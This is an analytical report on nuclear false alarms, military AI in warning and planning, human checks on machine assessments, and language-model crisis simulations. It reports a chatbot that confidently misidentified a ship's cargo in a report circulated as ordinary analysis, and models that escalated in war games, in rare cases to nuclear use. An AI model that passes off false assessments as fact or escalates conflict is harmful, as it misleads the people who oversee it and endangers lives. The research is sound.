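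Tarn's imaginary warning aid raised about one false alarm a year. The real American system led to threat assessment conferences more than twice as often, and none of them was prompted by a real attack.

### What made the crews doubt their screens?

American satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars detect the missile itself, so a fault in one is unlikely to cause the same error in the other. In 1979 and 1980, neither kind of sensor showed the attack that appeared on the warning screens, and this did more than anything else to establish that the alarms were false.

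The model of Tarn's aid shows how strong such evidence can be. In the model, a warning alone left a 4.3% chance of attack. Assume that working satellites and radars would both miss a mass attack only once in a thousand times, and would almost always show nothing if a computer fault had caused the warning. If neither showed an attack, the chance of one would fall to about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000. These figures are invented, and the calculation holds only if the sensors are working, as the officers in 1979 were able to confirm theirs were.

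Extra screens are a much weaker check on a warning than extra sensors. On 6 June 1980, displays at three command centres showed incoming missiles, but all three depended on the same minicomputer at NORAD. The random errors happened to give each centre a different number. If the numbers had matched, officers might have mistaken one fault for three confirmations.

A second sensor may also be missing or report too late. The Thule radar had no second sensor to check it in 1960, and Petrov had to make his judgement before his side's radars could detect anything. Missiles launched from submarines close to the coast leave the least time for a second sensor to report.

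Political context is a weaker safeguard than sensor checks, because it is least reassuring in a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that low tension made officers sceptical in November 1979. But relations had worsened over the previous year, according to the National Security Archive, and by the June 1980 false alarm the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. The sensor checks worked on both occasions. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down the Korean airliner and about six weeks before Able Archer, so the political situation gave him little reason for calm.

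*The size of the attack.* Five missiles seemed to Petrov too few for a real attack, because launching them would have left the United States open to a huge retaliation. But a few missiles could make sense as an attempt to destroy command posts before a larger attack. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the command posts and ground sensors. When SAC's screen first showed two submarine missiles, nobody dismissed the warning for showing too few. The simulated attack in 1979 was large enough to be believable, so its size did not help reveal the false alarm.

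### What would an AI aid have done?

An AI aid connected to the satellites and radars could probably have rejected the false missiles of June 1980 within seconds by comparing the displays with the sensor data and noticing that the numbers made no sense. It could also have checked the radar echoes at Thule against the moon's predicted position. In 1995, an aid might have matched Norway's launch notice to the radar track, but only if somebody had entered the notice in its database.

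The satellite alarm of 1983 would have been harder for an AI aid to recognize as false. A modern aid could calculate when the positions of the sun, clouds and a satellite are likely to cause a false alarm, but engineers learned how much this mattered partly from the 1983 alarm. An aid trained on earlier data might have classified the reflections as launches with high confidence. It could still have flagged that five missiles would be a strangely small attack, if its designers had given it information about what a real attack would probably look like.

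The false attack of November 1979 would have been hardest for an aid that read only NORAD's processed data, because the input was a realistic simulated attack. Nobody has recorded a real mass missile attack, so developers have to train and test such software largely on simulations. An aid trained that way might classify the test scenario as a perfect example of an attack. Only a direct connection to the sensors, or a reliable label on the test data, would have exposed the error.

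Podvig asks what would have happened in June 1980 if the screens had shown an AI system's assessment instead of a plain number. Operators already gave the random numbers a lot of weight, even though they could see the sensors had found nothing. Calling NORAD might not have helped if NORAD couldn't explain how the AI had reached its conclusion. Podvig also notes that the checklists gave operators no way to say they didn't trust the machine.

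An assessment aid that correctly rated an attack very unlikely would not necessarily have prevented the precautions. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the bombers' alert status had to rise after any missile warning, however unlikely it was to be real. The bombers needed to escape before missiles hit their bases, so SAC started their engines before resolving its doubts.

SAC later changed the rule. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD paper from July 1980, states that SAC would wait to take precautions until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or the sensors reported directly. The change required no better software, but it left the bombers less time to escape.

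Better filtering might also help an attacker. Hart and Goldwater worried that an enemy might send stray data into the system before a real attack, so that crews would still be looking for a computer fault when the missiles arrived. An aid that had learned to dismiss inconsistent warnings could also dismiss a real one, and Brown feared that people might do the same after enough false alarms.

### Would the checks work again?

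Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. Many further steps, all under the control of senior leaders, separated a bomber with its engines running from an attack. This argument is good, and it applies even more strongly to the 1979 alarm, when officers found the error before anyone ordered a nuclear alert. Bowsher nevertheless told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

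The safe endings cannot settle this disagreement. The superpowers have never fought a nuclear war, so every false alarm on record ended safely, whether the checks were excellent or the crews were lucky. Even if the checks failed in one serious alarm out of every five, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that they worked in all five of these alarms. A failed check would not necessarily lead to war either, so the absence of war is even weaker evidence of how often the checks fail.

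The 147 possible threats that the Americans dismissed in 18 months are better evidence, because they show that crews could handle ordinary false warnings week after week. But most were probably easy to dismiss, so they provide little evidence of how crews would handle an alarm during a crisis, or one that coincided with a real missile test. According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan raised both possibilities in his history of these incidents and argued that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape were overlooking weaknesses in the whole system.

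### Which alarms could the rival have seen?

Only a precaution that the rival notices can start a spiral. Apparently no forces moved during the 1960 alarm, and Petrov's alarm stayed inside the Soviet warning system. In 1995 Yeltsin himself told the public about his briefcase, after the alarm was over. That leaves the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 as possible triggers, because aircraft took off or started their engines.

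Moscow heard about both false alarms. On 14 November 1979 Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He had probably learned of it from American newspapers, and it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the aircraft at the time. Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". In June 1980 the Soviet foreign minister and the ambassador in Washington both asked about the new alarms. The Soviets responded with diplomatic complaints, days after the crews had stood down, and the declassified American records describe no Soviet alert in response.

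In 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and set off a chain reaction. One official would not rule it out, but hoped that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. It also helped that the alerts were short. The one on 3 June lasted 33 minutes, and SAC's crews were back in their barracks soon afterwards. This left Soviet analysts little time to notice the bombers, judge what they meant and persuade a commander to act.

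Software that watched American bases continuously could have done the first two of those things in minutes. If a Soviet commander had then armed real aircraft, American satellites and radio monitors might have detected them just as Strategic Air Command was standing down.

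## How much military warning work does AI do today?

By late 2026 the American military was routinely using AI to search satellite images and combine intelligence, and other militaries were doing the same or trying to. Most of this work is detection and assessment. Some tools also recommend actions, but no public document shows AI changing a military's posture without an order from a person. Militaries keep their warning systems secret, so the evidence comes mainly from speeches, contracts, research papers and leaks, and there is much more of it for the United States than for any other country. It covers the steps inside one military, with little on how a rival reacts.

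| Military | System or project | Public status | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Maven Smart System | In use | Detects, assesses, recommends targets |
| United States | Global Information Dominance Experiments | Trials since 2020 | Detects changes, assesses, recommends options |
| United States | Thunderforge | Contract awarded in 2025 | Recommends plans |
| United States | AI for nuclear command | Mostly plans | Would help people assess |
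| China | Missile-warning satellites and radars | In use | No confirmed role |
| China | ChatBIT and similar models | Research | Assesses and recommends |
| Russia | Perimeter | Reportedly still in service | No known role, though partly automatic |
| NATO | Maven Smart System NATO | Bought in 2025 | Assesses, helps with planning |
| Britain and northern European allies | Nordic Warden | In use in 2025 | Detects, assesses, sends warnings |

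### American intelligence and planning

American intelligence agencies used AI well before chatbots became popular. Fortune (2024) describes a Silicon Valley company that searched unclassified data for Chinese fentanyl traffickers and got far better results than people working alone. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, now puts satellite images, radar tracks and intelligence reports on one map.

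Some AI output reaches users without a person checking it. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that analyses American satellite imagery, said the agency had begun sending out reports produced without human involvement. The agency used a special template for them so that readers would know this.

Such software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, helping American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, according to a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that the strikes also relied on tools from the AI company Anthropic. One strike hit a school. CNN's sources blamed outdated intelligence that did not show the school, so the error may have been in the data before any software used it.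 The Decoder reports that Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. This was targeting in a war already under way, but a warning aid given old data could make the same mistake.

Planning software comes closer to recommending a change in military posture. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a system in which AI agents help staff draft and compare plans. Its first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, which watch China and Russia. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy for an "AI-first" force, with AI helping at every stage from campaign planning to attacks on individual targets.

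### Predicting a rival's moves days ahead

Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, has tested AI for the slower work of indications and warning. Its third Global Information Dominance Experiment, or GIDE 3, ran from 8 to 15 July 2021 and included all 11 top-level American commands. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) describes scenarios in which a "peer competitor" threatened supply routes such as the Panama Canal. Breaking Defense reports that the scenario began before any fighting.

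The software looked for changes in data from existing satellites, radars, undersea sensors and other sources. Staff could set thresholds that would trigger an alert, and someone could then point a satellite at the location. General Glen VanHerck, the head of Northern Command, said this gave commanders days of notice instead of the minutes or hours they were used to. The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that he wanted the time partly to "posture forces" and send messages that would deter the rival. In the last stage of the experiment, a tool called Matchmaker offered options for deterrence in a crisis and defence in a war, according to Air University.

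GIDE 3 tested most of one side's chain of steps, from detection to recommendation, and left any change of posture to commanders. VanHerck also hoped that early notice would provide "de-escalation options in crisis" (The Watch, 2021). But a government could use a few extra days to move aircraft as well as to call its rival.

The Pentagon has kept much of the experiment classified and has published no rate of false alarms. That rate matters when software watches many places at once. If it watches 1,000 sites, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of an unusual change with an innocent cause, the staff will get about one false alarm a day.

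The experiments continued in 2023 under the Pentagon's AI office, with the aim of "faster decision-making than our adversaries", according to the U.S. Navy's *DoD Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office Hosts Global Information Dominance Experiments* (2023). That summer Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran them, told Bloomberg that an LLM given secret data had taken ten minutes to answer a request that could take staff hours or days. It is not publicly known whether any command now moves forces because of such forecasts.

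### Missile warning and nuclear command

New weapons are making the fast side of warning harder. In *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot* (2026), the current head of NORAD and Northern Command told the Senate in March that China is working on missiles that partly orbit the Earth, which would complicate warning, and that Russia wants one that could approach from the south, away from the older radars. China has also begun to field a conventionally armed long-range missile that could reach Alaska. An infrared satellite could detect its launch but not what kind of warhead it carried.

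AI might help track such missiles. NORAD's staff and the Air Force have discussed using AI, according to Air University, but the published account contains no description of what it would do. General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would help leaders decide faster but must never decide for them. He was describing a decision aid that assesses information and perhaps suggests options.

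The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that AI is already entering the intelligence, targeting and decision support around nuclear weapons, where it could affect how leaders interpret a warning. This is plausible, because nuclear commanders read much of the same intelligence as other commanders. But the essay's examples of AI already in use come from conventional wars, in Ukraine and Iran, so they are weak evidence about nuclear warning.

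### China

For most of its nuclear history China planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. It is now building what its military calls early-warning counterstrike, a form of launch on warning. The Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, estimated that Chinese infrared satellites could detect a long-range missile within about 90 seconds of launch. A command centre would get the alert within three or four minutes, and large ground radars could then confirm it.

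These are American estimates, and there is no public evidence that AI makes the assessment. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A 2013 book on strategy by China's Academy of Military Science treats launching on a confirmed warning as consistent with that promise. On that reading, China could use nuclear weapons first if the warning turned out to be false.

Chinese researchers have written openly about AI decision aids. In 2024 Reuters reported on ChatBIT, an LLM that researchers, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, had adapted from a model released by the American company Meta to process intelligence and support operational decisions. The same year, the South China Morning Post described an "AI commander" that a Chinese military college had built for computer war games and kept in the laboratory. This research shows interest in such tools, but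 not whether Chinese headquarters use them. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed 59 Chinese-language articles and found that some Chinese military writers worry about poor data, untrustworthy systems and escalation.

Private Chinese companies may have gone further in detection. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of incidents, describes firms that used AI to find American troops and equipment in satellite images and open data, then posted the results on social media. Schuler, whose account of the Chinese ship appears below, also mentions an Iran-linked user of Anthropic's Claude who built software to track American naval positions from public information. So a state may no longer need its own satellites to notice a rival's precautions.

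### Russia and NATO

Russia's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", is partly automatic. Soviet engineers built it so that Moscow could retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to former Soviet officers, leaders switch it on in a crisis, and if it then detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the military command, it authorizes officers in a bunker to launch. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. It follows fixed rules and has no known AI, and because it responds to explosions, it has little to do with predicting an attack.

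Russia's defence ministry set up an AI department in 2022, but there is almost no reliable public evidence about AI in Russian military warning. Warning assessments could matter a great deal because Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use after reliable information about a massed launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross its border. A person or a program has to judge whether the information is reliable and whether the launch is massed.

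Some responses to a rival's movements are routine and need no new judgement. Guillot reports that NORAD aircraft intercepted long-range Russian aircraft 16 times in 2025 and four more times by mid-March 2026. Both sides have done this for decades, and it rarely leads to anything further. An AI aid that treated each flight as unexpected would be worse than the existing routine.

NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 for intelligence, targeting and planning at its military headquarters. The clearest European example of AI in warning, though, is the British-led Nordic Warden. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a group of northern European NATO members, announced it in January 2025. The software uses ships' position signals and other data to estimate the risk that each vessel poses to undersea cables and pipelines, then sends warnings to the force's members and NATO. Governments decide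 whether to send a patrol.

### Which decisions must people make?

American policy is strictest about the last step, the use of nuclear weapons. A December 2024 defence law states that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The Biden administration's broader 2022 nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or executing such a decision, which would include at least some warning work.

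Neither rule deals with a conventional dispersal or a reserve call-up. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but software that recommends moving aircraft isn't a weapon. The Pentagon's general principles that AI should be traceable, reliable and governable do apply to decision aids, but they set no test that an assessment must pass before forces move in response.

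Britain and France have promised human control over nuclear use, and China accepted the same principle in its 2024 agreement with the United States. China has also called for weapons that use AI to be under human control and for people to be able to suspend them. NATO's 2021 AI principles cover accountability and traceability. Russia accepts that people should control weapons but wants each state to decide how, and by 2025 it had made no comparable public promise about nuclear launch. All of these policies would let an officer approve a precaution because an AI assessment recommended it.

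### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that a false AI-assisted assessment had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. The story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relied entirely on unnamed sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

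An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the analyst also used AI to write up this conclusion as a standard intelligence report. The military circulated the report, and its familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary analysis.

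Commanders began planning to intercept the ship, according to four sources. Two of them said armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air. According to CNN's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials "dug deeper" into the report just before the operation, found that the analyst had produced it with AI, discovered the chatbot's mistake, and called the operation off.

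CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and did not specify its destination, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Without these details, it is hard to tell whether a better model would have avoided the error or whether the analyst had asked a question that the data could not answer.

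If the sources are right, this is the best public example of a false AI assessment leading a military to move forces. The AI assessed the cargo and helped write the report. People decided to circulate the report, plan the interception and send up the aircraft. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the chatbot recommended any of this, and no software changed a unit's posture automatically.

One source said that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and argues that the episode could have led to human extinction. An armed boarding in wartime could have gone wrong, but a similar mistake in 1993 ended without a shot being fired. American intelligence wrongly reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it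 in a Saudi port and found none. China angrily demanded an apology. The case also shows that analysts could produce a false cargo report, and commanders could act on it, without any AI.

The 2026 incident provides no evidence of a two-sided spiral. No source described China noticing the aircraft or putting its own forces on alert. The Chinese reaction that Feng reports came from analysts after CNN's story. They called for cooperation to stop technical failures from turning into crises.

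It was also easier to correct than a wrong judgement about intentions, because the cargo was a matter of fact that officials could check by going back to the intelligence, as the officers of 1979 went back to their satellites and radars. They had to do so without the kind of label that Whitworth's agency had put on its machine-made reports. Schuler writes that American military and intelligence organisations still use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

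## Do people restrain or pass on a machine's warning?

When a person must approve each change of posture that AI recommends, the growth of a precaution spiral depends partly on how often that person refuses. In the model, Tarn and Orsa could each answer the other's latest step with one 1.1 times as large, for a round-trip gain of 1.21. If officers on both sides turned down one recommendation in ten, the average response would fall to 0.99 times the other side's step and the gain to 0.98, so the steps would slowly shrink. If only Tarn's officers refused, they would have to turn down more than 17% of recommendations to bring the gain below 1.

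People can also strengthen their military's reaction to a rival. An officer might add a precaution that the software never recommended, or overrule its correct recommendation to stay calm.

No military has published how often its personnel rejected a machine's warning in a real crisis, so the evidence comes from experiments and games. Each tests one human decision, such as whether to accept a machine's advice or how to respond to a rival that uses machines.

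### Cadets and aircraft

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tried to measure both among 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from a nine-country survey in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

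Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The error rates below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

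| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same error, as a share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer despite correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI into an error. They switched to follow a thoroughly tested adviser nearly twice as often as one still in testing, while the public made almost no distinction. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person mattered little to either group.

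Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' better judgement, though they say they can't prove it. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than a coin toss, so many of them were probably guessing and had good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. But people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to make the error, so lessons about AI may not explain the gap.

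The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. About half the advice was correct, so an aversion rate of 45% of all rounds means that people kept their first answer in roughly nine in ten of the rounds where they received correct advice. In many of those rounds, their first answer must already have been right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

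Aversion can kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement that it was attacking.

The experiment is only a partial guide to military warning. A cadet could see from the wings that the machine was wrong, but Tarn's minister can't tell what Orsa intends from a photograph of scattered aircraft. The harder rounds, which hid one of the three features, were closer to the minister's situation, but the researchers left them out of the error rates because nobody could verify the advice. The experiment also didn't test whether people miss a threat because the machine gives no warning.

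### Do people distrust machines when it matters?

An older exercise seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) asked AI researchers and policy specialists to play national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. The players encountered AI first in data collection, then in decision support and finally in targeting. They expressed more confidence in human sources than in machine ones, but the study did not measure how much more.

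Some players explained that leaders learn how much to doubt a human source but have no such experience with algorithms. Others replied that people probably overrate human intelligence too. The policy specialists distrusted systems they found hard to understand and couldn't tell which of the fictional systems were technically realistic.

This distrust would slow a spiral only if it changed what people did. The players were wary of many of the systems but willing to leave them running during the crisis, partly to see how well they worked. They readily accepted a tool for reducing casualties, but the tool most likely to warn them about a spiral, which estimated the risk of escalation, was far more controversial.

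The players also knew which information came from a machine, but the American commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship in 2026 apparently did not. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The analyst may have shown that bias, but the commanders seem to have trusted what they thought was a colleague's work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs crisis games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. With AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment".

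Some evidence also comes from war, though it is disputed. Israel used a system called Lavender to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza. In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) repeats an account, which he notes is largely unverified, from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a person sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds on a target, checking only that it was a man. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of certainty commanders had chosen to accept. If so, better training for individual officers would not have changed much, because their superiors had set the standard.

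### How do people react to a rival's AI?

Leaders must also respond to a rival whose warnings pass through software they can't see. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran games about this in early 2023 with 29 players who each had at least ten years of national security experience. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the players represented Green State, a nuclear power whose small ally had a maritime dispute with Purple State, which also had nuclear weapons.

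The organisers split the players at random. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew only that Purple had AI. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which were scripted to escalate regardless of what the players did.

In the first round each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, ranging from quiet diplomacy to military pressure. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly in average forcefulness, but the informed group chose the mildest signals ten times and the uninformed group four times. Moderately forceful moves made up 36% of the informed group's choices and 60% of the uninformed group's. In the third round, after Purple had struck Green's warning radars, satellites and airfields, the uninformed players chose significantly stronger conventional attacks, hoping a hard blow would end the crisis. The informed players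 preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

The games' design doesn't support CSIS's broad conclusion that these results run counter to the claim that AI creates a security dilemma. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games tested the effect of knowing about that AI and included no comparison with a rival without it. CSIS itself recommends adding that comparison. The sample was also small, and players discussed the crisis within their groups, so their choices were not 29 independent observations.

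The players' discussions show something closer to a precaution spiral than the statistics do. Both groups wanted to send more surveillance forces to the region to get early warning of Purple's next move. They recognised that Purple's automated warning system might mistake this for escalation, but decided the information was worth the risk. Because Purple was following a script, the game could not show whether it would have reacted.

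According to CSIS, software trained on past deployments would learn that extra surveillance is common and war is rare, which would help keep its estimate of an attack low. But Tarn's aid also started from a very low estimate and still recommended dispersing the aircraft.

Newer work has not yet filled the gap. Rautenbach argues for simple games that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, with and without an AI aid, to isolate its effect on the players. In February, the European Leadership Network (2026) described a workshop that used a prototype crisis simulation, with uncertain reports and AI-assisted inputs, to prompt discussion of how groups judge such information under pressure. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a June conference paper, argues that decision aids may push nuclear decision-makers towards aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. The CSIS games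 can't test this claim, because they varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not the help the players themselves received.

### When automation is the threat

A state may also want its rival to know that a machine controls its nuclear weapons. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. A machine that would launch regardless could make the threat more believable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) compares this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

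They tested the idea on 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read a version with an explicit nuclear threat. In some versions Vladimir Putin kept control of the decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. The members of Parliament read both the Putin and AI versions.

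In the first survey, explicit threats raised the share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon from 35% to 56% and lowered support for striking Russian forces from 54% to 45%. Automating the threat raised the average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry it out by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share strongly opposed to defying Putin from 10.9% to 20%.

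The wording of that first survey favoured such a result because it stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later surveys dropped that line. All three found some advantage for automated threats, but Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, while the members of Parliament did not.

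These surveys concern an aggressor's threat to launch nuclear weapons, which is very different from a frightened state moving its aircraft. People who believed the threat became less willing to fight, which would slow an exchange of military moves. But explicit threats also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more defence spending, as the security dilemma would predict.

The larger worry is that leaders might see such results as a reason to automate. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz warn that states may be tempted to automate nuclear launch because it would help them coerce rivals. A leader who wanted that advantage would have a reason to remove the officer who might refuse to act on a false alarm. The rival, unable to see whether that officer was still there, might then respond like the uninformed players in the CSIS games.

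Human control doesn't guarantee restraint either. Schwartz and Horowitz also describe war games, published in 2023, that Schneider and two colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some teams had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, and many used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of teams with that ability chose to launch a nuclear attack. The games tested whether teams would exploit a rival's weakness, and had little to do with AI warning.

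### Accurate reports and poor judgement

A person who checks every fact may still judge badly. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI could contribute to a nuclear war by giving leaders more information than they can digest, much of it alarming and some of it false. It could do this without launching a weapon or even recommending a strike. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official sees the movement as possible military preparations.

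Slovic and Lin's main psychological evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined a winnable ground war with Iran that the United States could end sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Support was 31.6% when the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6%, in a separate group, when it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin call this "psychic numbing", meaning that people's feelings stop growing in proportion to the number of victims.

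The participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%. The smaller strike apparently looked moderate next to the larger one. A military decision aid could have a similar effect without making a factual error. If Tarn's software listed a general mobilization beside a limited call-up, a minister who would have rejected the call-up on its own might see it as restrained.

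*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) identifies related biases in leaders, including overconfidence and the prominence effect, in which one conspicuous goal, such as stopping an attack, crowds out other concerns. McDermott adds that AI often magnifies human biases because it learns from human material.

The claim that people are poor at restraint is better supported than the claim that AI makes them worse at it. The survey involved no AI, and its participants were choosing a nuclear strike in a war under way. The drop to 5.1% also suggests that a well-chosen comparison can restrain people. Software that showed Tarn's minister the likely Orsan response beside each precaution might make the precautions less attractive.

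### When is a human check independent?

Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks what a promise to keep a human "in the loop" would mean if a president's only information came from screens run by a language model. The president could refuse but would have little basis for doing so.

A human check is most useful when the person's errors have different causes from the machine's. Suppose two officers each approve 20% of a decision aid's mistaken recommendations. If their errors are unrelated, both will approve only 4% of the mistakes. If they rely on the same summary and always judge it alike, 20% will get through, the same as with one officer.

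An officer needs time to find a mistake. Ten seconds was enough to compare an aircraft's tail with a picture, but finding out why Orsa moved its aircraft could take hours. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship because they found the error just before the operation, and they might have been too late if it had moved faster. Slow steps such as reserve call-ups therefore leave more time for a real check than missile warnings do.

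The officer also needs evidence that the aid didn't supply. A technical expert in the Institute for Security and Technology exercise distinguished between using an algorithm to suggest a hypothesis and using it to confirm one. If Tarn's officer treats "Orsa may be preparing to attack" as a hypothesis, the next step is to look for evidence that would distinguish an aggressor from a frightened neighbour, or to telephone Orsa. Petrov, for instance, was able to compare his satellites' report with his own idea of what a real attack would look like.

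Someone with the time and evidence to doubt a warning still can't stop it if they aren't allowed to reject it. In June 1980, American bomber crews had to start their engines after a missile warning, however unlikely it seemed. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures can instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who followed such a procedure would pass on false alarms even without automation bias.

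Finally, the officer must be able to wait without ruining their career. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people usually blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, but warning officers are probably an exception because preventing a missed attack is their job. Suppose a missed attack would cause Tarn's officer 999 units of personal harm and a needless alert only 1. Under the model's formula, the officer does best to approve an alert whenever the chance of attack is above 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. The aid's estimate is already 0.1% at the start of an ordinary week, so almost any warning would be enough.

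If the officer's penalty for a needless alert were 10 units, the officer's threshold would rise to about 1%, the same as the state's in the model. Tarn could raise the threshold to that level by reviewing needless alerts as well as missed warnings. It could also reduce the penalty for an officer who had good reasons to wait but turned out to be wrong. Taken too far, either change would make officers slow to report a real attack.

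## What do language models do when they play rival states?

Researchers can have language models play each side in a simulated crisis and rerun it many times, which they can't do with real governments. These games test how a player chooses a response and how its rival reacts. They reveal little about detection, because each player usually receives an exact account of the other's moves.

### Eight nations and a crisis near Taiwan

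*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early set of these games. In each game, copies of a single model played eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The five models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

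All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even in a scenario that began without a conflict. The nations they played tended to arm against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Some of the reasons in the models' outputs concerned deterrence or the advantage of striking first. Rivera and colleagues had described some of the nations as wanting to change the world order, so their neighbours had good reason to arm. The pattern therefore resembles a security dilemma but differs from one between purely defensive states.

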